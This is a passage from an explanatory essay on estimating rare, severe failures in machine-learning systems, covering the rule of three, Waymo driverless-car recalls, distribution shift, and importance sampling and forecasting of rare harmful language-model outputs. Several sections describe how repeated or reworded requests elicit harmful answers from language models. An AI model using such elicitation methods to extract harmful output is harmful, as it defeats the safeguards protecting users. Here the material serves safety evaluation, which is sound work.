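| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

Over a million uses, the manufacturer should expect one disaster but still has a 37% chance of seeing none. Angell and colleagues use the same numbers in a footnote but treat the chance of at least one failure as np, which would make it 100%. This approximation is accurate only when np is well below 1. When the failure probability varies between inputs, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* calls the aggregate risk.

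Software failures are probably not independent, since a million cars with the same reader can all meet the same snowstorm on the same afternoon. The expected number of failures is still np, but the failures cluster, so a year with none and a year with very many are both more likely than the formula implies.

Developers of language models typically test them on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send billions a day. If one query in a million causes a failure, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of containing a failure, and two billion queries would produce about 2,000 failures.

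### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a test of n cases contains no failure at all. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and engineers can calculate how far above. They look for the rate p at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three in statistics says that if n trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean cases for reader B, we can therefore be 95% confident that disasters happen in fewer than about 3 uses in 10,000, a limit 300 times B's actual rate.

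Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company that decides one accident in which its car is at fault outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The car is worth putting on the road only if it has fewer than one such accident per 100 million miles, a rate of 10⁻⁸ per mile. By the rule of three, the company needs 300 million miles without such an accident to show this with 95% confidence. After 100 million, it could claim about 63% confidence. A single accident during the test would raise the requirement for 95% confidence to about 474 million miles.

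In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles of driving it would take to assess the safety of driverless cars on American roads. Human drivers had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would require about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars 400 years. The measurement would take even longer if the cars were safer. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

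When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, their successors at Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. That is nearly the distance in the RAND calculation, but those miles were not free of deaths. *Data*, an Arizona news article on Waymo's record, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him.

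At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. That is too few for a firm comparison, so Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category. It reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, based on data through March 2026. Waymo pools the miles driven by several software versions, so its figures describe the fleet's past performance better than that of the latest release.

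### The argument for separate treatment

These calculations are part of a general argument that developers should define, measure and reduce severe rare failures separately from average error. The argument has four premises.

1. A small share of cases accounts for most of the expected harm.
2. Training and testing on averages give developers little information about those cases.
3. Wide use reaches the cases anyway.
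4. Adversaries look for them.

Either wide use or the presence of adversaries is enough, together with the other two premises. A drone program that flies ten times a year may never reach its one-in-a-million failure by accident, but it still needs separate treatment if someone wants to bring the drone down.

Whether harm is concentrated depends on the application. For reader B, one use in a million accounts for 99% of the expected cost. If the disaster cost 1,000, that share would be 9%. It is hard to think of any error in a film recommendation program that would matter so much. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* reports that much of the risk from language models often comes from the few queries with the highest failure probabilities, but that very low probabilities can also add up across many queries. In that case the harm is rare but spread across many queries, so developers have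 no particular failure to find and repair.

Uesato and colleagues provide good evidence that random testing gives little information about rare failures. They trained agents to keep a simulated human body standing, and counted a fall as a catastrophic failure. Training took somewhat under 300,000 episodes, and a typical trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Testers who started the agent in random poses would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, so the test would have to be longer than the training. In another experiment, they compared 50 versions of an agent from different points in its training. After 500,000 random test episodes, 36 of the versions had never fallen, so the testers had no basis for choosing among them.

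The versions also did not become steadily more reliable during training, although average reward in such tasks usually rises fairly steadily. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of falls, which left the agent very few failures to learn from. Some of the unevenness may be due to chance, because they tested each version for 160,000 episodes, and an agent that falls once in 110,000 episodes would fall only once or twice in that many.

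The case for the third premise is mostly arithmetic, but the way developers train language models strengthens it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that undesirable answers are often common in a newly trained model, and that later training makes them improbable without removing them. This reduces the harm per use, but it also makes the remaining failures so rare that an ordinary test will almost certainly give an estimated rate of zero.

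When an adversary chooses the inputs, the average failure rate no longer measures the risk. Uesato and colleagues show that a tester who knows φ(x), the probability of failure in situation x, finds a failure fastest by repeatedly trying the situation with the highest φ(x), and an attacker can do the same. If a sign reader always fails on one picture in a million, ordinary drivers will see it fail about once per million pictures, but an attacker who can reproduce that picture can make it fail every time. Repetition also helps attackers when no input fails every time. A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer has a 63% chance of producing at least one if someone sends it 10,000 times.

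### The expected-cost objection

A decision theorist could reply that no second measure is needed. The disaster contributes 1.00 of reader B's expected loss of 1.01, and ordinary errors contribute the other 0.01, so an average that correctly weights errors by their severity already ranks A first. On this view, expected loss is an adequate measure, but the test estimated it poorly.

The objection is correct about the goal. If the manufacturer knows the costs and probabilities and cares only about the total, the expected loss fully accounts for the tail. The case for treating the tail separately has to rest on how hard it is to estimate the expected loss and train on it.

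Uesato and colleagues set out the difficulty of estimation with a standard inequality. If losses lie between 0 and a, a test has probability at least 1 − δ of not underestimating the expected loss by more than ε when

n ≥ a² ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 150 cases if no loss exceeds 1, and to 150 trillion if losses go up to 1,000,000. The inequality is pessimistic because it uses only the range of the losses. Based on the actual variance of the losses, reader B needs about 400 million cases to bring the standard deviation of the estimated average down to 0.05, while reader A needs 19. Using the right losses therefore makes the average much harder to measure.

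Training has the same problem. If the loss function weights errors by their severity, B's disaster contributes a hundred times as much to the expected loss as all of B's ordinary errors. But a training set of 100,000 random examples has a 90% chance of containing no such case, and then the large weight has no effect on the parameters. If the case does occur, its weight makes the training step about a million times as large as the step for an ordinary error, which could undo much of what the model has learned.

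Developers can do better by changing which cases they train and test the system on. Uesato and colleagues trained their simulated driving agent on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test, and its failure rate fell roughly twentyfold. Testing methods that beat random testing also concentrate on difficult cases. Someone who cares only about expected loss can support all of this work, because it lowers expected loss. The disagreement over whether the tail needs a separate goal is therefore largely about words, since the tail needs separate work either way.

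### Adversaries and the missing distribution

That reply covers accidents better than attacks. An accident rate has a true value, and a larger or better-designed test gets closer to it. An attacker's inputs have no fixed probability that a test could estimate. Suppose that in a share a of uses, an attacker presents the worst input in S. The expected cost is then

(1 − a) R(f) + a W(f)

If attackers reach reader B's disaster in one use in 10,000, its expected loss rises from about 1 to about 101. The average can therefore include adversaries, but only once someone knows the worst case, W(f), which then becomes part of the average. The share a also changes with the system. It may be zero until somebody discovers the weakness, rise quickly when the discovery spreads, and fall again after a repair. The rule of three assumes the same failure probability in every trial, so a million clean uses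 before the discovery are very weak evidence about the failure rate in the week after it.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* avoids this problem by assuming that adversaries do not adapt. A language model writes 100,000 queries from a fixed instruction, and the forecast is for further queries from the same source. It therefore does not cover someone who reads the refusals and rewrites the request in response. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, even with no hostile purpose, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

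One can still compute an expected cost against adversaries by assigning a probability to every possible attacker and strategy, but those probabilities would be judgements, not estimates from a random sample. A worst-case bound does not depend on them, because the average loss is at most W(f) under any distribution on S, including one that an attacker picks after studying the system. This is a strong reason to use the worst case against adversaries, provided that S contains the inputs they can produce.

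### When a worst-case standard is too strict

If S is too large, the worst case is equally bad for every system. Any sign reader fails on a sign completely covered by snow, so a manufacturer cannot choose between readers by comparing their worst cases over all weather. Language models that sample their answers raise the same difficulty. They normally give every possible text a probability above zero, so they would all fail a requirement that harmful answers be impossible. All five models that Angell and colleagues tested would have failed even a weaker requirement, that a model give no harmful answer to any of the 313 requests in 10,000 attempts each. That requirement would not have distinguished Olmo-3-7B, which gave harmful answers to 17.9% of the requests, from Llama-3.2-1B, which did so for 99.5%.

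*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* defines the behaviour frequency as the share of queries whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Developers can reduce that share gradually and use it to compare models, but whoever chooses the threshold has to justify it.

A strict standard can also lead to more deaths if it keeps a safer system out of use. *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), RAND's announcement of a study on waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars, reports that crashes killed more than 35,000 people in the United States in 2015. The study found that releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo cites this result in its own favour and has an obvious interest in it. But Clubic reports that researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway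 Safety, which American car insurers fund, also found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. A rule that no driverless car may ever be involved in a death would have kept those cars off the road, and the motorcyclist's crash would have broken it even though he ran into the Waymo car.

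## Rare and unfamiliar inputs

In machine-learning safety, a "rare case" can be an input that is uncommon in the training distribution, one that was uncommon there but is now common where people use the system, one from a situation that nobody foresaw, or an ordinary input that produces a rare output. The distinction matters because extra data or tests reveal only some of these failures.

### Four kinds of rare case

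Stop signs can appear in many uncommon ways, such as tilted, half hidden by a hedge or displayed on an LED panel. Hendrycks also lists signs that a driver should ignore, such as one on a shirt, on an open gate, or held upside down by a traffic officer. If such pictures occur in the training distribution, a large enough training or test set drawn from it will contain them. But if a kind of picture has a probability of one in a million, engineers need a hundred million random pictures to expect a hundred training examples.

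Distribution shift can make a rare input common. Suppose a band that sells shirts with a stop sign on them plays a concert in a town with driverless taxis. If these shirts appeared in one in a million training images, they may appear in one in a hundred of the images the taxis record that evening. Collecting more data like the training set would still be a very slow way to find a failure caused by the shirts, but engineers who knew where to test could probably find it with 300 pictures taken outside the concert hall.

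A black swan usually means a severe event that nobody planned for. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading programs overreacted to odd movements in the market and then to the effects of each other's trades. This feedback loop wiped out about a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. Replaying old prices through one program would not have revealed the loop, because recorded prices don't respond to what the program sells. A simulation with many programs trading against each other might have revealed it, but someone would first have had to suspect the problem. More data or more of the usual testing reveals such an event only by luck.

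Language models that sample their answers can also give a rare output to an ordinary input. Asking the same question many times can reveal a failure that may not appear when more questions are asked once each. Some methods estimate the failure rate with fewer repetitions.

Writers use the term "black swan" inconsistently. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a report on how developers could argue that an AI system is safe, calls an input a black swan if it is rare enough for an evaluation to miss but common enough to occur in use. A larger test would find such an input. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) argues that black swans can also arise in an unchanging world, when people misjudge how likely or how costly an event is. In that case, the evidence may already exist, but nobody thinks it worth collecting.

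### What changes when a distribution shifts

The probability of meeting a picture x with the right label y is the product of two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x)

P(x) is how often the picture x occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely each label y is to be the right one for it. If a new law requires cars to stop for school buses on the far side of the road, P(y | x) changes because the right answer for the same scene is now different. If a taxi company expands from city streets to freeways, P(x) changes because its cars encounter different scenes, though most of the right answers stay the same.

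When only the scenes change, the expected loss under the new distribution Q follows from losses on the old one:

R_Q(f) = Σ Q(x) ℓ(f(x), y) = Σ P(x) · [Q(x)/P(x)] · ℓ(f(x), y)

Each loss counts Q(x)/P(x) times as much as before. Suppose the stop-sign reader misreads 5% of pictures with road works and 0.05% of all others. If road works appear in one picture in a thousand, its error rate is about 0.055%. On a route where they appear in one picture in ten, the same reader's error rate is about 0.55%, ten times as high. Engineers could calculate this in advance from their old test results. But the calculation is impossible where P(x) is zero, because there is no old loss to reweight, and unreliable where P(x) is small. In a test of 10,000 pictures, the 5% figure would be based on about ten pictures with road works.

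Waymo's driverless taxis operate in several cities, so their crash rates give a rough real-world measure of how well a system handles shift. By June 2026, the cars' rates ranged from 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while comparable human rates ranged from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The cars' rate varied much less between cities than the human rate, which suggests that the system copes well with moderate changes of setting. None of these cities gets appreciable snow, so the figures don't show how the cars would handle a snow-covered stop sign.

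Early crash figures from a new city can be misleading. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough for a police report was 68% lower than human drivers' overall, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin sample was small, however, and Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, notes that the company was still testing there. By June 2026, after 21 million miles in Austin, Waymo reported 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had.

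### Driverless taxis on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, had said that month that "the edge cases are different" on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). One of its engineering directors mentioned construction and police activity in particular. The failures that followed therefore came from a distribution shift that the company had expected, and were not black swans.

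The main documents are the recall reports that Waymo has to file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the spring. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese news article, summarises a later filing for the autumn.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April 2026 | In six events, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into freeway work zones in Phoenix |
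| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo's safety committee meets and restricts freeway driving |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software in all its driverless cars; freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cars enter closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo restricts where its cars may drive, to keep them away from closed lanes |
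| 9 November | Three more cars enter a work zone marked with cones |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the department cited two incidents. On 5 November three cars drove into a construction zone, and on 6 November a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department also stressed that these events came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May. Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters had caused no collisions or injuries, and it paused freeway rides in its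 other markets too.

Over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, however, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. This is strong evidence about average harm on city streets, and the institute's independent study of an earlier period supports it. But the human figures exclude freeways, and Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. The institute's data end before the freeway service began. The crash statistics describe a different input distribution, so they don't contradict the regulator.

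The regulator's evidence has the opposite limitation. It shows that a specific failure happened repeatedly and recurred after a repair, but not how often it happens, because neither the department's statement nor the recall report says how many closures the cars passed correctly, or how often human drivers enter closed lanes. The absence of collisions also doesn't show that the entries were harmless. If the eleven entries in the autumn were independent, the absence of a collision would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with collisions in up to 24% of such entries. They probably weren't independent, since cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same row of cones, so the absence of collisions is even weaker evidence of safety.

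The crash rates should carry the most weight in deciding whether to replace human taxi drivers in Phoenix, but someone responsible for a road crew on Route 101 should give most weight to the closure record.

### Competent errors

A car that enters a closed lane may show no sign of trouble and, as Tiền Phong points out, can keep driving at speed. Hendrycks calls this kind of failure, in which a system skilfully carries out the wrong routine, a competent error. For example, a digital assistant might know how to book a flight with a credit card but book one to the wrong city. A related failure is goal misgeneralisation, in which training has given an agent the wrong goal.

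NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) documents an example involving Waymo's cars, which were designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Some cars running it stopped correctly for a school bus with flashing red lights, but the software then classified the waiting car as blocking the bus and drove it on. The cars smoothly performed a normally useful routine, clearing the way for a bus, when children might have been crossing. The routine had not caused this behaviour before August, so experience with the old version could not have revealed the problem.

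Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, after such events became more frequent, and had repaired the software in all 3,067 cars by 17 November. There were twelve traffic citations and no collisions. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 and that most of the violations in question happened after the update, so the repair may not have been enough.

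A crash in May 2026 resembles Hendrycks's case of the traffic officer with the stop sign. A Waymo car stopped correctly at an officer's hand signal. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove off without permission and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. The software had recognised the unusual signal, which is the ability an image-recognition test would measure, but it stopped following the instruction once the officer was out of view.

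### More varied and simulated data

The most direct way to handle an uncommon input is to make it common in training. Engineers can search their recordings for more examples, alter existing pictures by adding rain or tilting a sign, or build scenes in a simulator. If they raise the share of pictures with road works from one in a thousand to one in ten, errors on those pictures have a hundred times as much influence on the training loss. Driving on real roads also supplies examples. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so they regularly encounter pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars.

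Simulation can also reproduce events too dangerous to stage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that it avoids many deadly human mistakes. But records of human crashes sample only human failures, so they are unlikely to include seven cars in one day driving between the same kind of cones, or a car that stops for a school bus and then drives on to get out of its way.

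Simulated data covers only what somebody thought to simulate, and a simulated work zone may lack whatever makes real ones difficult. More examples also won't fix a fault in another part of the system. Waymo's July filing gives two possible causes for the freeway entries: the software failed to recognise the work zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Extra pictures of cones would help with the first, but a car with the second fault could still drive between cones it had recognised.

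### Recognising the unfamiliar and abstaining

A system that can't handle every input might at least detect the ones it can't handle and pass them to a person. An anomaly detector gives each input a score for how unlike the training data it is, and raises an alarm above some threshold. Alternatively, the system can use its own estimate q of the probability that its answer is wrong. If a wrong answer costs L and asking for help costs c, it should ask whenever

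qL > c

If an accident counts as a loss of 10,000 and a short delay as a loss of 1, the car should ask for help whenever the chance of an accident exceeds one in 10,000.

This rule needs accurate estimates of q. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70% are right. Engineers can check this on ordinary test data, but Hendrycks considers calibration on unfamiliar data the harder problem, and that is where abstention matters most. Detectors can also fail on unfamiliar data. In 2021, those for large images still could not reliably flag random noise as unfamiliar. Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If one input in 100,000 is truly unfamiliar, a detector that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. Operators may then stop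 paying attention.

Neither method is well suited to competent errors. For example, a school bus with its lights flashing is a familiar object, so an input detector is unlikely to flag it.

The cost c can also change suddenly, because remote staff who can easily answer one car's request for help can be overwhelmed by a thousand at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut that hit nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that requests piled up, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre, criticises an approach that treats each car as independent of the rest of the fleet.

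### Acting cautiously under uncertainty

A car can also choose an action that is acceptable under every plausible interpretation of the scene. If a shape ahead might be a puddle or a deep flood, slowing down does little harm if it is a puddle but may not be enough if it is a flood, whereas stopping is safe in both cases unless another car is close behind. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a failure of this kind. On faster roads, Waymo's software could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow the car without stopping it.

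Smart Cities Dive reports that after the power cut, Waymo changed its software so that cars would cross dark junctions "more decisively". Within half a year, the company needed its cars to be less hesitant at dark traffic lights and more hesitant at floods, so no single setting for caution would have solved both problems. Caution about one danger can even cause another. Waymo named giving too much weight to other hazards as one of the two causes of the freeway entries.

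Companies can make a whole fleet more cautious by limiting where and when it operates. According to NHTSA's letter on the flooding recall, Waymo's interim remedy was to tighten its weather limits and update its maps. This reduces the number of difficult inputs without making the cars any better at handling them. It also requires the company to know where those inputs occur. The three freeway entries of 9 November, for example, happened three days after Waymo had restricted its cars' routes.

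### Redundancy

The last response is to accept that parts of a system will fail and to keep one failure from becoming a disaster. If a camera and a radar each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 times, and their misses are independent, both will miss it once in 100 million times. Independence matters more than the quality of either sensor. If 1% of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects both, both will miss the obstacle about once in a million times, a hundred times as often.

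In the school-bus cases, Waymo told NHTSA that the sensors and software for avoiding people and collisions were still fully functional while the cars drove past the buses. This is how redundancy is meant to work, because a separate function could still have braked for a child even though the decision to drive was wrong. Redundancy doesn't help when all the layers depend on the same faulty judgement. Cameras, radar and laser sensors may all detect the cones correctly, but the car will still enter the lane if the planning software gives other hazards a higher priority.

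Remote staff are another layer, and the power cut weakened it just when cars at thousands of junctions needed it. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem during the blackout appeared to be an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. The Flash Crash was a more extreme case of the same problem. Trading programs that react to the same prices in the same way can all fail together, so a market with many programs may lack redundancy even if no single program matters much.

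### Learning from shocks

All these responses work best against dangers that someone has at least roughly imagined. Jin and Lee (2025) argue in *Position* that developers should therefore stop treating robustness as something to certify once before release. Since unforeseen events will keep happening, a system should be "antifragile", a term from the writer Nassim Taleb for things that improve when subjected to shocks.

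Their argument compares the real environment M with the environment as developers picture it. Let V(π) be the expected total reward of policy π in the real environment, π* the policy that is actually best, and π† the one that looks best in the developers' picture. The robustness gap is

Δ = V(π*) − V(π†)

the reward lost by planning for the wrong world. Jin and Lee define a black swan as a large gap. For a single decision they find no gap, because beliefs that exaggerate rewards without changing their order still pick out the same best action. With at least three states and two steps, they show that one can construct mistaken beliefs under which the best-looking policy is disastrous.

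The theorem does not prove their conclusion that black swans are inevitable in complex systems. It shows that such beliefs can be constructed, but not that developers hold them, and a developer with an accurate picture would have no gap. Their historical argument is more convincing. Researchers repeatedly dismissed new kinds of attack on machine-learning systems as impractical until somebody demonstrated them. This makes further surprises very likely, which is enough to justify the practical recommendation.

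Jin and Lee call a system antifragile if its average gap falls over successive updates, and fragile if it rises. They accept that avoiding every rare failure is unrealistic, and want most of the shocks to come from simulations and small trials where failure is recoverable. This answers the objection that systems should not learn about fatal crashes by having them. Measurement is a harder problem, because calculating Δ requires the best policy for the real world, which nobody knows. The average can also fall while one dangerous failure remains.

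Waymo's record illustrates both points. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the company's crash rate per million miles is falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. But after the incidents of April and May, Waymo improved the system's recognition of work zones, changed the system's priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a work zone, and cars still entered closed lanes eleven times in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that all 4,488 of the company's driverless cars were under recall in late November.

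Learning from shocks is therefore worth adding to the other responses, but a repair counts as learning only if it also works on cases unlike the ones that prompted it. For the freeway fault, that would mean testing the new software on closures with different cones, signs and police vehicles, and measuring how often the cars enter the closures they encounter.

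## Estimating failure rates too low for ordinary testing

A reliability of 99.9% means one failure in 1,000 uses, and 99.999% means one in 100,000. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that near-perfect benchmark scores hide such differences between language models, and that measuring failure rates this low takes an impractically large number of answers. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of 99.999% reliability takes about 300,000 test cases without a single failure. Researchers use fewer cases mainly by making failures more common in the test than in real use and correcting for the difference, or by measuring how close ordinary cases come to failure and extrapolating.

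### Sampling where failures are common

As before, the failure rate is the average of φ(x), the probability of failure in situation x, under the input distribution P:

p = Σ P(x) φ(x)

Now choose another distribution Q, called the proposal, under which failures are more common. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) changes nothing:

p = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · φ(x)

But the sum is now an average over inputs drawn from Q, with each failure multiplied by the likelihood ratio P(x)/Q(x). Testers can therefore draw n inputs from Q, record c = 1 for a failure and c = 0 otherwise, and calculate

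p̂ = (1/n) Σ [P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)] cᵢ

Importance sampling estimates the failure rate p by drawing test inputs from a proposal distribution Q and reweighting the failures. If Q makes an input 1,000 times as common as it is in real use, a failure on that input counts a thousandth as much. On average, the estimate p̂ equals p, provided that Q gives some probability to every input that can occur in real use and cause a failure.

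Suppose low sun shines straight into the camera in one picture in 10,000, and the stop-sign reader fails on 10% of these pictures and on no others. Its failure rate is 0.00001, and an ordinary test of 1,000 pictures has a 99% chance of finding nothing. The engineers instead build a test in which half the pictures have low sun. Each of these has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Among 1,000 test pictures, about 500 have low sun and the reader fails on about 50 of them, so the estimate is

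(50 × 0.0002) / 1,000 = 0.00001

The standard deviation of this estimate is about 14% of its value. Ordinary sampling would need about 5.3 million pictures to be as precise.

Now suppose the reader also fails every time a road worker holds the sign, which happens in 9 pictures in 100,000. The true failure rate is then 0.0001, ten times as high. The engineers don't know this and build the same test as before. There is a 96% chance that none of their 1,000 pictures shows a sign held by a road worker. The estimate is then still about 0.00001, with the same narrow margin of error, and the reader looks ten times safer than it is. In the other 4% of tests, a single such picture has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to about 0.002, twenty times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average over all possible tests, but the engineers run only one. An ordinary test of the same size would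 have been about twice as likely to include a road worker's sign.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error. If r is the probability of a failure under the proposal, then

Var(p̂)/p² = (1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

The term (1 − r)/r gets smaller as the proposal makes failures more common. χ² measures how much the mix of failures under the proposal differs from the mix in real use. It is zero if the proposal makes every kind of failure more common by the same factor. When low sun is the only cause of failure, r is 0.05 and χ² is zero, which gives the 14% above. When the road workers are included, χ² is about 900, and the true standard deviation is about 420% of the failure rate. The engineers would not notice, because they can only calculate χ² from the failures in their own test, which all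 have the same cause.

A perfect proposal would produce only failures, in their real proportions, and a single draw from it would give p exactly. But building it would require already knowing p, so practical methods have to find a good proposal without knowing in advance where the system fails.

### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues applied importance sampling to the testing of learned agents, using data from earlier versions of the agent to build the proposal distribution. By the end of training, their simulated humanoid fell too rarely for anyone to learn a pattern from its falls, but earlier versions fell much more often. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on these earlier falls to predict the probability of failure from the starting pose and from facts about the version, such as how long it had trained. The training runs had already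 produced this data, so no more had to be collected.

The method relies on old and new versions failing in related ways. Suppose the failure probability is a product g(x)h(θ), where g depends on the starting situation x and h on the version θ. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, it supplies 1,000 times as many examples from which to learn g. The predictor may get h badly wrong for the final version, but this error multiplies every prediction by the same number, so it changes neither the ranking of the situations nor the proposal. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the final version fails in ways that look nothing like the earlier failures.

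Testers can choose the starting situation x but not the chance events that follow it. Uesato and colleagues prove that the best proposal in this case draws x with probability proportional to P(x)√φ(x), where φ(x) is the probability that x ends in failure. If one situation is 100 times as likely as another to end in a fall, its weight relative to P is only ten times as large. To sample from the proposal, they draw a situation from P and run the agent on it with probability equal to the square root of the predicted failure probability. Otherwise they discard the situation, which takes almost no computation compared with running the agent.

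They tried the method on the humanoid and on a simulated car, where any collision with a wall counted as a failure. The table gives the number of episodes needed to find a failure (the median over five agents) and to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three of the true value with 95% probability.

| | Simulated car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one failure, random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
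| Finding one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Estimating the failure rate, random starts | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimating the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

Finding a failure took a median of 198 times less testing for the car and 3,100 times less for the humanoid. Estimating the failure rate took 14 and 34 times less. The reduction is smaller for estimation because it has to include all the weak spots in the right proportions, while one weak spot is enough to find a failure. The larger reductions are relevant to someone who wants to repair an agent, but someone deciding whether to release it needs the rate.

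Random testing of the humanoid took 77 hours on average to find a fall, while the predictor needed 70 minutes of training and 6 minutes of testing. Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which restarts the agent from every pose that had made an earlier version fall. It usually beat random testing on the humanoid, but it found no falls for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to cope with those poses but not with similar ones.

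There is good evidence that the predictor missed no important kind of fall. Uesato and colleagues ran 20 million ordinary episodes of the humanoid to measure its true failure rate, and the estimates agreed with it. This check was practical because the humanoid was simulated. A company testing real cars would use the method because it could not run the equivalent of 20 million episodes, so it could not check its estimates this way.

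### Forecasting from the queries closest to failure

Before releasing a language model, a developer may have found no failures in 1,000 test queries and want to know what to expect in 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* extrapolates from the test queries that came closest to failure. A query's elicitation probability is the paper's term for the probability that the query produces a failure. Even if every answer in the test was harmless, some queries will have had an elicitation probability of one in a million and others one in a thousand, and the pattern among the highest probabilities contains information about untested queries.

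Let T(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. A test of 1,000 queries gives a rough value for T(1,000), but T(100,000) is out of its range. The method turns each elicitation probability u into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln u)

which is higher for higher u. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that under fairly general conditions the maximum of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. The method assumes the Gumbel type, whose upper tail falls off exponentially. For high scores, the share of queries above ψ is then about exp(aψ + b), with a negative. Setting this share equal to 1/n gives the score ψₙ that one query in n exceeds:

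ln(1/n) = aψₙ + b

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a

T(n) = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))

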